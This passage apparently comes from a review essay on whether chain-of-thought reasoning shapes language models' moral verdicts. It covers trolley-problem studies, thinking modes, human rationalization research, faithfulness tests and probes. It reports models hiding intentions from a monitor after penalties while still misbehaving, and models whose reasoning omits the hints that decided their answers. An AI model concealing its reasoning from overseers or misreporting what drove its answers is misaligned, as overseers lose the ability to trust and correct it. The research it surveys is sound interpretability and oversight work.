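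GPT-4o-mini's answers are weak evidence for a different reason. When Himmelreich rephrased the trolley question so that "yes" meant leaving the lever alone, the model still said "yes" 91% of the time. Both reasoning models passed this check. But GPT-4o's answers to two of the wordings show that a model can give the utilitarian answer to the trolley case without a chain of thought.

The footbridge results fit Greene's prediction better. When the prompt described the case, o3-mini answered "yes" 71% of the time and o3 43%, while the other two models never did. Most of this difference did not show up with the original wording, because o3-mini refused to answer 86% of the time and o3 55%.

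Even so, o3 does not seem to have a settled view. It recommended pushing in 43% of its responses to the described case, and in 88% of its responses to the question about permissibility it said that pushing was not allowed. On any ordinary moral theory, if someone should do a thing, it is permissible. (The second question also left out the description, which may account for some of the change.)

A model's answers can also change when the prompt stays the same. GPT-4o answered "yes" to the original trolley question 30% of the time on 5 March 2026 and 14% nine days later, with the same model version and settings. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI changed its safety filters or other supporting software. It is also somewhat unclear what a "yes" measures, because in people, willingness to sacrifice one person for five can go with selfish or antisocial attitudes rather than impartial concern for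 everyone's welfare.

Neither experiment can show that reasoning caused the difference on the footbridge case, because o3 and o3-mini differ from GPT-4o in much more than their chains of thought. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* found that o1 had much the same preferences as GPT-4o in the Moral Machine's self-driving-car dilemmas, while o1-mini almost always saved the larger group. Since o1 and o1-mini are both reasoning models, the shift that Pfeffer and colleagues observed may have been specific to o1-mini.

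### Reasoning before or after the decision

A cleaner test keeps the model the same and changes when it reasons. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, using 640 dilemmas modeled on the Moral Machine. Each dilemma was a choice between two groups of one to five members, which differed in age, gender, social status or fitness. In one condition, the model reasoned step by step before deciding. In the other, it decided immediately and explained its verdict afterwards.

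When the groups differed in size, the researchers calculated the extra lives the model saved as a share of the extra lives it could have saved. Always choosing the smaller group would score 0, always choosing the larger would score 1, and tossing a coin would score about 0.5. The average score across all models was 0.64 when the decision came before the reasoning and 0.79 when it came after.

The stated reasons moved the other way, becoming more deontological when models reasoned before deciding. Samway and colleagues had another model sort the reasons into 16 types, half of them consequentialist (judging an act by its results, as utilitarians do) and half deontological. Reasons about the number of lives or people's future contributions counted as consequentialist, and reasons about equality, the law or protecting the vulnerable as deontological. The share of consequentialist reasons minus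 the share of deontological ones was 0.23 in explanations given after the decision and 0.05 in reasoning before it. If every reason falls into one of the two groups, about 62% were consequentialist after the decision and 53%, close to an even split, before it.

The researchers' classification of equality as a deontological reason may partly explain why models save more lives while citing consequences less. If a model saves five criminals instead of one doctor because every life counts the same, it has given a deontological reason for a utilitarian verdict. Models that cited equality more often did tend to save the larger group more often.

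These dilemmas contain nothing like pushing a man off a bridge, which makes it harder to attribute the higher score to deliberation overcoming an emotional reaction, as Greene's theory would. Samway and colleagues suggest instead that a model that answers before reasoning relies on associations with the kinds of people involved, such as doctors and criminals, and that reasoning directs its attention to the numbers. Reasoning may also just make the choices less random. A score of 0.64 is not far above chance, and a model that interpreted the dilemma correctly but often answered at random would improve in the same way.

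The researchers also compared six reasoning models with their closest ordinary counterparts. The ordinary models, too, wrote out their reasoning step by step before deciding.

| Ordinary model → reasoning model | Extra lives saved | Balance of reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B → QwQ 32B | 0.77 → 0.93 | −0.09 → 0.18 |
| Qwen 3 30B, thinking off → on | 0.92 → 0.94 | −0.04 → 0.13 |
| Qwen 3 32B, thinking off → on | 0.95 → 1.00 | −0.23 → −0.01 |
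| Llama 3.1 8B → R1 Llama 8B | 0.58 → 0.87 | −0.08 → 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B → R1 Llama 70B | 0.74 → 0.99 | −0.12 → −0.09 |
| DeepSeek V3 → DeepSeek R1 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.09 → 0.05 |

The reasoning models saved more lives in every pair, and in five of the six pairs their reasons were more consequentialist. But when the same model reasoned before deciding instead of after, its reasons became less consequentialist. More reasoning evidently has no single effect on the reasons a model gives.

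The largest gains came from the two Llama pairs, where the reasoning model had undergone further training. In the two Qwen 3 pairs, which differ only in whether thinking is on, the score rose by 0.02 and 0.05, although it had little room to rise. Training can also raise the score without any reasoning mode. Samway and colleagues compared four other models before and after training on preferred answers, and all four saved more lives afterwards. Training may therefore explain some of the apparent effect of longer thinking in the table.

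### The same model with thinking on and off

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, by the independent researcher Sai Sourabh Madur, avoids this problem by testing each model in instant and thinking mode with the same weights. Five models, all available by April 2026, judged 100 scenarios, including trolley problems, harmless violations of taboos and policy questions such as predictive policing. They gave a verdict first, then picked the ethical framework they had used from six options (utilitarian, deontological, virtue ethics, care ethics, contractualist or other). Each model judged each scenario three times in each mode, and Madur compared the majority answers.

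| | Verdict changed | Framework changed | Thinking tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 9% | 33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 11% | 84 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 10% | 532 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 19% | 912 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 15% | 2,639 |

Thinking rarely changed a model's verdict, and the models did not generally become more utilitarian. DeepSeek chose the utilitarian label for 48% of its responses with thinking and 43% without. GPT-5.5 chose both the utilitarian and the deontological label slightly more often with thinking, and the other three models barely changed. None of these shifts was statistically significant.

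In their instant answers to the two classic cases, given without a chain of thought, all five models approved of pulling the lever, and all but Gemini 3 Flash disapproved of pushing the man. These four matched the human pattern, and they objected that pushing him uses a person as a means, a familiar argument in moral philosophy. Both cases are so widely discussed that the models probably learned the usual verdicts from their training text. Learning them this way would require neither an emotional reaction nor deliberation to overcome it.

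In every model, the framework changed more often than the verdict, so Madur infers that thinking relabels the rationale more often than it changes the decision. But even within the same mode, a model's verdict varied across the three repetitions on 0 to 7 of the 100 scenarios, and its framework on 4 to 22.

To see how much change such noise can produce, suppose a model wavers between two frameworks and picks the first with probability *p* each time. Then:

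chance that three answers are not all the same = 3p(1 − p)

chance that the majority picks the first framework: q = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

chance that two separate majorities differ = 2q(1 − q)

At p = 0.5, three answers differ among themselves 75% of the time and two majorities differ 50% of the time. At p = 0.9, the figures are 27% and about 5%. Two majorities therefore differ at most two-thirds as often as three answers do. Even if thinking had no effect, we should expect up to about 15 changes between modes for a model that varied its framework on 22 scenarios, and no more than 3 for one that varied it on 4.

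The observed changes in framework, 9 to 19 per hundred, are thus partly noise and for some models could be mostly noise. Noise could also account for up to about 5 verdict changes per hundred, and the highest observed figure was 9. The inference about relabeling is weaker still. Frameworks varied more than verdicts even with thinking off, which is unsurprising given six possible frameworks and only two verdicts. The gap between the two rates is therefore weak evidence about what thinking does.

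The models are also hard to compare because they wrote very different amounts while thinking, as the last column of the table shows. Claude's 33 tokens amount to a sentence or two, while Qwen's 2,639 would fill several pages. Claude's near-perfect stability may only show that it hardly thought. The two models that wrote the most also changed the most verdicts, but Gemini wrote over six times as much as GPT-5.5 and changed fewer. Google's software also did not let Madur turn off Gemini's thinking completely, so the comparison for that model is between minimal and low thinking.

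Thinking may have more effect where models disagree. All five models gave the same instant verdict on 79 scenarios, and thinking ended that agreement on only four of them. On the other 21 scenarios, an average of 5.4 of the 10 possible pairs of models agreed in instant mode and 6.7 in thinking mode. The study made so many comparisons that this increase could easily be a coincidence.

Thinking longer may also make a model's verdicts more consistent. Madur wrote ten scenarios in three versions each, changing details such as a person's nationality, age or occupation. DeepSeek judged the versions differently in three scenarios without thinking and in one with thinking. GPT-5.5 and Qwen each went from two to one. These are very small numbers, and some of the inconsistency may have been justified. In one scenario, DeepSeek excused an unemployed parent who stole food for children who had not eaten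 for two days, but not a middle-class professional who simply didn't pay, and most people would regard that difference as relevant.

### Whether thinking protects against the wording

If reasoning helped a model work out its verdict on a case, the layout of the question should affect that verdict less. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested this with four reasoning models from 2025 (o3-mini, Claude with extended thinking, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B) on 1,200 versions of their Reddit conflicts. They asked for the verdict first, asked for the explanation first, or moved the instructions into the system prompt, where developers normally put standing instructions. None of these changes adds information about the conflict.

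The reasoning models changed 19.4% of their verdicts, ranging from 17.2% for o3-mini to 22.9% for QwQ-32B. Ordinary models had changed between 22% and 28% of theirs when the researchers compared the same formats in pairs. Reasoning may have helped a little, but the rates are not strictly comparable, because the ordinary models' rates come from 100 unaltered posts, whereas most of the 1,200 versions contained other edits. Some of the 19.4% must also be random variation, which the researchers measured only for the ordinary models.

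The researchers could read the chains of thought of three of the four models. In 46% of these chains, the model checked or reconsidered its conclusion. A model's verdicts agreed across all three formats 38% of the time when it checked itself in every format, compared with 76% when it never did. Ambiguous conflicts probably cause both the checking and the instability, since different models tended to check themselves on the same posts. Even so, checking did not always bring a model to the same verdict. QwQ-32B often wrote "but wait" and went through the alternatives again without settling on one.

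Newer models may do better, since reasoning greatly reduced Claude Opus 5's format biases in Huang's tests. But Huang used well-known dilemmas, while van Nuenen and Sachdeva used unfamiliar stories in which who is to blame is often debatable.

### Thinking in groups

Models can also think longer by discussing a case with copies of themselves. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had six models, including GPT-4.1 and two reasoning models, rate how acceptable it is to harm one person to benefit others. Each model rated the dilemma alone, then again after six rounds of discussion in a pair or a group of three. Each copy gave its final rating in private.

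After a discussion, the models rated it more acceptable to harm someone directly, as in the footbridge case. The odds of a higher rating rose by about 80%. All six models shifted this way, although GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. Ratings did not change significantly on dilemmas with indirect harm, like the trolley case. This result looks more like Greene's prediction than any other result on models, because the extra deliberation changed ratings significantly only where he would expect it to have an emotional reaction to overcome.

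Like groups of models, groups of people become more utilitarian when they discuss such dilemmas, but apparently for a different reason. Keshmirian and colleagues used a questionnaire that separately measures sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to moral rules and preference for inaction. According to earlier research, discussion makes people more sensitive to consequences and leaves the other two unchanged. Depending on the model, the groups of models instead gave less weight to moral rules or became more impartial between strangers and people close to them.

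The experiment also can't show that longer thought caused the shift. The researchers told the copies to work towards a shared judgment, which gave them a reason to accommodate one another that a single model doesn't have. A fairer comparison would let one model reason alone for as long as the group did over its six rounds.

### An imitation of mental load

Greene's 2008 experiment has no exact counterpart in models, because a model has no separate store of attention for a second task to occupy. The closest attempt is *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, by Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), who presented the same dilemmas to six models as text or as a picture. The picture showed the scene in a video-game style and included the written description. The ratio of people saved to people killed by acting ranged from 1:10 to 10:1.

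When the dilemma was given as text, most models chose to act more often as the ratio of lives saved to lives lost rose. For Llama-3.2-90B, the probability of acting rose from 0.1 when ten people would die to save one, to 0.6 when one would die to save ten. When the dilemma was given as a picture, the probability stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 regardless of the numbers. When the models first described the picture and then decided from their own description, most of them behaved much as they had with plain text, so the extra detail in the scene did not cause the difference. The models could also read the writing in the pictures almost perfectly.

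Yang and colleagues interpret this as pictures triggering something like intuition, which overrides more careful reasoning. Greene's theory predicts roughly this loss of sensitivity to the numbers in a person who cannot deliberate. But it also predicts that such a person will fall back on the rule against harming someone, and one model, LLaVA-v1.6-34B, did the reverse. It rarely acted when it read the dilemmas as text, but when it saw them as pictures it acted almost every time, even if that meant killing ten people to save one.

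## What post-hoc justification is, and how to test for it from the text

Madur suspected that thinking relabels a model's reasons more often than it changes the verdict. Psychologists have long suspected something similar about people. Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, tells the story of Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who decide to sleep together once while traveling in France. They use two forms of contraception, keep the night secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people immediately say that this was wrong and then look for a reason. They mention inbreeding, but remember the contraception, or say the siblings will be hurt, though the story makes clear that no harm came to them. Many eventually say something like "I don't know, I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong."

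Haidt calls this moral dumbfounding and explains it with his social intuitionist model. In this model, a quick intuition causes the judgment, and reasoning comes afterwards, usually because somebody has asked for a justification. The person then reasons like a lawyer building a case rather than a judge looking for the truth. The reasons they give can still have an influence, but mostly on other people, by triggering new intuitions in them. Haidt thinks private reasoning only rarely changes a person's own judgment, either by force of logic or because they imagine someone else's position and feel differently.

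A correlation between reasons and judgments doesn't show which produced the other. People who believe that life begins at conception generally oppose abortion, which might mean that the belief produces the judgment, but Haidt points out that the judgment could equally well produce the belief. Similarly, agreement between a model's reasoning and its verdict doesn't show that the reasoning produced the verdict.

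Critics dispute whether people are dumbfounded by the story of Julie and Mark. The psychologist Edward Royzman and colleagues found that many people don't believe the assurance that nothing bad will come of what the two do. These people have a reason for their verdict, even if the interviewer keeps ruling it out. This objection is weaker for some of Haidt's earlier stories, such as one about a family that eats its dead pet dog. Most participants agreed that nobody was hurt, but usually still called the act wrong. But "it's disrespectful" is also a reason, unless one assumes that only harm counts.

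### Mistaken reports and ready-made reasons

People also misreport the causes of more ordinary choices. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which researchers laid out four identical pairs of stockings and asked 52 passersby which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it had mattered, nearly everyone said no.

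Nisbett and Wilson also describe an experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. People had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. Once they were stuck, Maier casually set one of the cords swinging, and typically within 45 seconds they tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third reported the hint, even after persistent questioning. One participant, a psychology professor, credited a mental image of monkeys swinging from trees. Before the real hint, Maier showed some people a useless one, a weight twirling on a cord. All of them said the useless hint had helped and the real one had not.

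Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people don't observe the causes of their choices but infer them from general ideas about what is likely to cause such a choice. People's reports are therefore accurate when the real cause is plausible. However, Nisbett and Wilson say they picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, and *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that their review of earlier research was selective and that their own data may reflect what participants thought the experimenters wanted.

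In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then sometimes secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. Most didn't notice, and gave reasons for choosing the face they had been handed. These explanations differed very little from the ones people gave for their real choices, so the wording of an explanation may not reveal that it is made up.

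Reasoning puzzles produce the same behavior. In Peter Wason's card task, each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and people pick the cards they need to turn over to test a rule. If the rule is "a card with a B has a 3 on the back", most people pick the B and the 3. They should pick the B and any card showing a number other than 3, since only those can break the rule. In 1975, Wason and Jonathan Evans also tried the rule "a card with a B does *not* have a 3 on the back". People again tended to pick the B and the 3, which is now correct, and they correctly explained that a B with a 3 would break the rule. For the original rule, they explained the same choice by saying that a B with a 3 would confirm it. They had apparently picked the cards named in the rule both times and then found a reason that fitted.

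In a follow-up, Evans and Wason gave different groups different solutions, told each group that its solution was correct, and asked people to justify it. People tended to find reasons for whichever solution they got, usually with great confidence. According to *Reasoning, Biases and Dual Processes* (2016), Wason's studies led to the first dual-process theory of reasoning. The theory is now known for the idea that slow thinking corrects fast thinking, although slow thinking defended it in these experiments.

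### Why rationalizing might be useful

Mercier and Sperber argue that people reason mainly to justify themselves and persuade others. If so, it is normal for people to use reasoning to find arguments for what they already believe, and others do most of the correcting because they are better at seeing the flaws in those arguments.

Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, defends rationalization on other grounds. Instincts, habits and social norms contain useful information, but not as beliefs that a person can reason with. An infant who crawls to a ledge and pulls back by instinct does not yet believe that heights are dangerous. If the infant then attributes the retreat to that belief and adopts it, the explanation is false, but the belief is true and will be useful later. Cushman therefore calls rationalization a useful fiction. If he is right, people who rationalize more should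 make better plans afterwards, but there is little direct evidence that they do. Stafford, in the reply *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, questions the evidence for rationalization itself.

### Four notions that are easy to confuse

Suppose a teacher asks a model whether to accept a student's late essay, and the model recommends accepting it. Its written reasoning could be flawed in several ways.

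Post-hoc justification is reasoning produced for an answer that was settled before the reasoning began. For example, a model asked whether to accept a late essay might settle on accepting it as soon as it has read the question, then write that the delay was short, even though nothing it wrote would have changed its recommendation.

Reasoning is unfaithful if it doesn't report what actually determined the answer. For example, the teacher mentioned that the student is the principal's son, and this tips the model towards accepting the late work, but the model writes only that the delay was short.

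In motivated reasoning, a preference for one conclusion biases how the model finds and weighs reasons. For example, the teacher says she would love to be able to say yes. The model then lists every point in favor, including the short delay, looks for flaws in every point against, and answers yes. The reasoning did produce the answer, but the bias made any other answer unlikely.

In a reason-verdict mismatch, the stated reasons don't support the answer. For example, a model writes that deadlines must apply equally to everyone, then recommends accepting a late essay.

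A careful reader can detect a mismatch from the text alone. The other three defects depend on what caused the answer, and the same sentence about the short delay could appear with any of them.

Post-hoc reasoning and unfaithful reasoning can also occur separately. If the model writes "my first reaction was to accept, and here is what supports that", its reasoning may be post-hoc but faithful. If it works through the arguments and changes its mind partway, but never mentions that the principal's son influenced it, its reasoning is unfaithful but not post-hoc.

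### Post-hoc reasoning can be true

A doctor who recognizes measles at a glance may then point out the rash and the fever to a student. The explanation comes after the diagnosis, but it is true and supports the diagnosis, and it may even name the features the doctor recognized. Similarly, a model may arrive at 5 cents for the bat-and-ball problem instantly and then write out correct algebra. Post-hoc reasoning can therefore be correct even if it played no part in producing the answer.

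The distinction is even harder to draw when people check their first answer. Someone who thinks of 10 cents might add up the prices to confirm it, find that the total is wrong and look for another answer. Someone who starts with 5 cents does the same sum and keeps the answer. Both began with an answer and looked for support, which sounds like justification, but they were also deliberating, because the check could have changed their minds. On Evans and Stanovich's account, checking a first answer in this way is the normal role of Type 2 thinking.

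An answer therefore counts as settled only if it would have stayed the same had the reasoning turned out differently. Researchers can test this in a model by changing the reasoning and running the model again, but they can seldom find out with a person.

### Planting a hint

The best-known test for unfaithful reasoning resembles Maier's experiment. A researcher asks a model a question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, often a wrong one. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch. The researcher then checks whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

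Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced a version of this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), using GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. They hinted at an answer, either by giving the models worked examples in which the correct option was always (A) or by having the user suggest an answer. The hints lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points. The models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answers and almost never mentioned the hints.

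Those models wrote out their reasoning only when asked. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the test on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. These rates are close to the rate for Maier's participants, but the comparison is loose because Maier questioned people repeatedly, while nobody asked the models what had influenced them.

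The test has to allow for switches that would have happened by chance. Suppose a model switches to the hinted answer on 30 questions and mentions the hint on 10 of them. If it would have switched on 5 of the 30 without the hint, those 5 don't count, and the rate of mentioning the hint is 10 out of 25, or 40%, instead of 33%.

Even after this correction, the test shows only that the reasoning left something out, not when the model settled on its answer. The hint might have fixed the answer at once, making the reasoning post-hoc. Or it might have biased the reasoning that led the model step by step to the hinted answer, which is closer to motivated reasoning.

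### Cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake

Other tests check whether the answer depends on the written reasoning. Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tried several in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). In one, they cut off a chain of thought partway and had the model answer immediately. In another, they inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there.

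A model might solve the bat-and-ball problem by writing "let the ball cost x", then "2x + 1.00 = 1.10", then "2x = 0.10". If it answers "5 cents" when a researcher cuts it off after the first line, it did not need the other lines. If the researcher instead changes the last line to "2x = 0.20" and the model answers "10 cents", it is relying on the written steps.

| | The answer changes | The answer stays the same |
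|---|---|---|
| Reasoning cut short | The missing part mattered | The missing part was a justification, or a check that the answer passed |
| Mistake inserted | The model relied on the text | The model ignored the text, or noticed the mistake |

Results that suggest post-hoc reasoning are harder to interpret, because each can also be explained without it. The text sometimes helps decide between the two explanations. For example, a model that writes "wait, that should be 0.10" has evidently read the mistake and corrected it.

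Lanham and colleagues found that altering a model's written reasoning often changed its answer on some multiple-choice tests but hardly ever did on others. Larger models depended less on their reasoning on most of the tasks, as one would expect if they could solve more of the problem in a single pass.

Samway and colleagues compare reasoning written before a verdict with reasoning written after it. This is the same kind of test, because an explanation written after the verdict is necessarily post-hoc.

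### A model trained to justify supplied answers

A test for post-hoc reasoning is easier to trust if it works on a model whose reasoning is known to be post-hoc. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, built such a model from OLMo-3-7B-Think, an openly available reasoning model. They trained it on 5,000 examples for each of three tasks, such as counting the business days between two dates. Each prompt included the correct answer, and the model learned to write out the reasoning anyway.

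They then measured how much each answer depended on the reasoning before it. If p₁ is the probability that the model gives its answer after its reasoning, and p₀ is the probability that it gives the same answer without any reasoning, then:

necessity = (log p₁ − log p₀) / −(log p₁ + log p₀)

The score is 0 if the reasoning makes no difference, and approaches 1 as the answer becomes impossible without it. The model's necessity score fell on all three tasks as training went on, so the measure detected the post-hoc reasoning.

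However, the absolute scores can be misleading. If reasoning raises the probability of an answer from 10% to 90%, necessity is 0.91. If it raises the probability from 90% to 99%, necessity is still 0.83, although the model would nearly always have given the same answer without reasoning. Liu and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by comparing each model with its own earlier state.

This was also an easy case, because the researchers left the correct answer in the prompt when they removed the reasoning to calculate p₀, so the model only had to copy it. A model that had reached its answer by intuition would have no answer in the prompt to copy. Low necessity also shows only that a model could have answered without its reasoning. The model may still have used the reasoning when it had it, just as a person who knows that 17 × 24 is 408 can still work it out to make sure.

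The training also shows that reasoning can be both true and post-hoc. The model learned from correct chains of thought with the answers in the prompts, and a comparison model learned from the same chains without the answers in the prompts. Only the prompts made the first model's training set post-hoc, so someone who read just the reasoning could not have told the two sets apart.

A model may also need the extra tokens in its reasoning but not their content, because each token gives the network another pass in which to compute. Liu and colleagues trained another version to write irrelevant reasoning before giving the correct answer, such as reasoning about dates when the question was about a string of zeros and ones. To detect this, they replaced a model's reasoning with unrelated text of the same length. If the answer remains as likely as before, the content of the reasoning didn't matter.

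### An early verdict that still depends on its justification

A model can settle on a verdict early and still be influenced by the justification that follows. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (Devasier, 2026) reports an example in LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model. Such a model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over many steps, in any order, so it can choose the verdict before writing the sentence that leads up to it.

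LLaDA judged 500 factual claims true or false from supplied evidence. It settled on a verdict within the first few steps, even when told to put the justification first, and was right 86% to 89% of the time. Devasier then kept the verdict blank until the model had written a set share of the justification. Waiting until 25% was written made no difference, but accuracy fell to 79.2% at 50% and to 71.9% at 90%. The model often favored the correct verdict at first, then abandoned it as errors accumulated in its justification.

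So the justification could change the verdict, though in this case for the worse. To test the dependence directly, Devasier forced wrong verdicts on the model and had it fill in the justifications. In 56% of cases, it defended the wrong verdict, mostly with bad logic and sometimes with invented facts. In the other 44%, it wrote a justification that contradicted the verdict and supported the correct one. When the model had to choose a verdict based on these corrupted justifications, its accuracy was 57.3%, compared with 97.1% when it used justifications written by people.

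The high score is unsurprising because the human justifications were written to support the right verdict. The drop to 57.3% is more informative. LLaDA produced a verdict early, but that verdict could still change. It is less clear whether models that write from left to right behave similarly, because their verdict can't influence the text before it unless they have already computed it in some way, and because the justifications here were very short, at about 48 tokens.

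### When the task needs the reasoning

Many researchers think that the hint tests make written reasoning look less informative than it is. A model can follow a hint such as "the answer is C" without writing anything, so it is not very surprising when the model doesn't mention the hint. If the hint were in a code that took ten steps to decipher, the model would probably have to write out the steps, and a reader would see them. Liu and colleagues cite the evaluation organization METR, among others, for the view that chains of thought may be reliable only when a model needs them to do the task.

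Their own tasks meet this condition, since a small Qwen3 model solved fewer than 20% of the problems without a chain of thought and more than 90% with one. On such problems, the reasoning must usually contribute to the answer, though it could still leave out other influences. Even an incomplete chain of thought can be useful to read. OpenAI researchers found that a monitoring model caught far more misbehavior when it could read another model's reasoning than when it could see only that model's actions. But when they penalized bad intentions in the monitored model's reasoning during training, it learned to hide them and continued to misbehave.

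This defense is less reassuring for moral verdicts, because models can usually give one immediately, and in Madur's tests thinking changed at most 9% of them. By METR's criterion, moral questions are among those where the written reasoning is least reliable as a guide to what produced the answer.

### Social pressure inside moral reasoning

In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-4o and several from the Llama and Qwen families, factual and moral questions with two options each. They put a hint before each question, saying that experts or a large majority favored one of the options, without explaining why.

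On moral questions, strongly worded misleading notes turned 37.1% of the models' initially correct answers into wrong ones, and strongly worded helpful notes corrected 36.8% of the wrong answers. The models were more selective on factual questions, where misleading notes changed 31.8% of correct answers and helpful notes fixed 40.2% of wrong ones. "Correct" here means matching the label in a published dataset, and before any pressure the models matched the moral labels only 50.3% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would. Models whose own answers bear no relation to the labels have no way to tell which notes are helpful, so these results are weak evidence for Kim and Flanigan's conclusion that models can't tell good moral pressure from bad.

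Misleading notes changed 37.1% of the models' initially correct moral answers without reasoning and 50.7% with a brief chain of thought. Much of this increase comes from the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, whose rate rose from 11.5% to 90.7%. Excluding that model, the average rises only from about 40% to 46%. Three of the nine models changed fewer answers with reasoning, but GPT-4o's rate rose from 13.1% to 34.1%. When Kim and Flanigan removed the limit of one or two sentences on its reasoning, GPT-4o changed its answer in response to claims of expert support 56% of the time.

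They also examined 500 chains of thought in which a model had given in to a misleading note, half of them on moral questions. In 81.6% of the moral cases, the pressure had become part of the reasoning. For example, one model wrote that people commonly accept staying up late to help a boss, and that this suggests it is morally acceptable. In another 16%, the reasoning supported the original answer, but the model gave the other one anyway. This mismatch was more common on factual questions, at 34.8%. One model correctly explained that turning up the volume changes a sound wave's amplitude and not its frequency, rejected option B for that reason, and then answered B.

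Kim and Flanigan call the moral cases rationalization rather than deliberation, but their own results give some reason to doubt this. If the note had settled the answer before the reasoning began, allowing GPT-4o to reason should not have made it give in so much more often. It seems likelier that GPT-4o reasoned from a bad premise in the note. The instructions also differed between the two conditions, but the models allowed to reason were told to ignore "irrelevant social noise", which should have made them give in less. The 81.6% is approximate, because GPT-4o-mini did the sorting and had only a sentence or two of reasoning to judge by.

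### High-minded reasons for other choices

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, looked for mismatches between models' reasons and their verdicts that arise without any pressure. They gave 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1, six classic dilemmas. In one, a man named Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that may save his dying wife. Other models then graded the responses on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment, through following social rules, to applying universal principles.

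The models gave reasons from the top two stages in 86% of responses. Among human adults, about half reason at stage 4, which concerns law and social order, and only about a fifth at the top two stages. The models' stage hardly varied between dilemmas. Kasat and colleagues suggest that models learn the language of mature moral reasoning from training that rewards it, and call this "moral ventriloquism".

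For most models, reasons and choices nevertheless went together. Their association was 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is strong for data of this kind. Some models gave stage 5 and 6 reasons for choices that the researchers considered more typical of stages 3 and 4. This mismatch was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in DeepSeek R1 and the thinking version of Qwen3-235B.

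A choice probably can't have a stage, because Kohlberg graded people's reasons, and either choice can rest on reasons from any stage. Two people could both appeal to principle, one saying that Heinz should steal the drug because life matters more than property, and the other that he shouldn't because a just law must bind everyone equally. Some of the mismatches may therefore come from the grading, which Kasat and colleagues did not check against human judgments.

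A real mismatch would show that the stated principles did not determine the choice, but it would not show that the model chose first. A model can reason soundly and still slip at the end, as Bard did when it worked out which two letters to turn over and then named only one. To find out whether a model had chosen before it wrote anything, researchers have to look at its internal activity, for example with probes.

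## Whether the answer is already inside the model before it reasons

For every token a language model processes, each layer produces a list of numbers, usually a few thousand long. These numbers are the model's internal activity. At the last token before the chain of thought, they depend only on the prompt. If researchers can read the final answer from them, the model may have a pre-committed answer, meaning one fixed before it writes any reasoning.

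### How a probe reads an answer

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's internal activity. One of the simplest kinds is the difference-of-means probe. Suppose a model answers hundreds of yes-or-no questions, and its activity just before it reasons consists of only two numbers. A researcher sorts the questions by the answer the model eventually gave and averages the activity in each group. If the averages are (2, 1) for "yes" and (0, 1) for "no", the probe is the difference between them:

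(2, 1) − (0, 1) = (2, 0)

This is an arrow that points from "no" towards "yes". Now the model reads a new question, and its activity is (1.5, 2). The researcher measures how closely this lines up with the arrow by taking the cosine of the angle between them:

(1.5 × 2 + 2 × 0) / (2.5 × 2) = 3 / 5 = 0.6

Here 2.5 is the length of (1.5, 2) and 2 is the length of the arrow. The cosine is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

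A score of 0.6 means little until one compares it with the scores of other questions. Researchers usually summarize the comparison as the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a random question the model answered "yes" scores higher than a random question it answered "no". If three "yes" questions score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two "no" questions score 0.5 and 0.1, then five of the six pairs are in the right order, and the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A useless probe has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. Researchers calculate the AUC on questions they did not use to train the probe, because a probe can also learn accidental patterns in its training questions.

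### Steering and the control direction

A probe might predict the answer from activity that doesn't influence it, just as a barometer predicts storms without causing them. Researchers test for this influence by steering, which means adding or subtracting a chosen direction in the model's internal activity and checking whether its behavior changes. Subtracting the arrow from (1.5, 2) gives (−0.5, 2), which moves the question from the "yes" side to the "no" side. If the model now answers "no", the direction seems to influence the answer.

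However, a large enough push in any direction can damage a model. If the model can no longer follow a yes-or-no question and guesses, about half its answers will change. Researchers therefore also steer in a control direction, such as an arrow of the same length at right angles to the probe, which could be (0, 2) in the example. The probe's direction has a specific effect only if it changes more answers than the control direction does.

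### Four kinds of question in five small models

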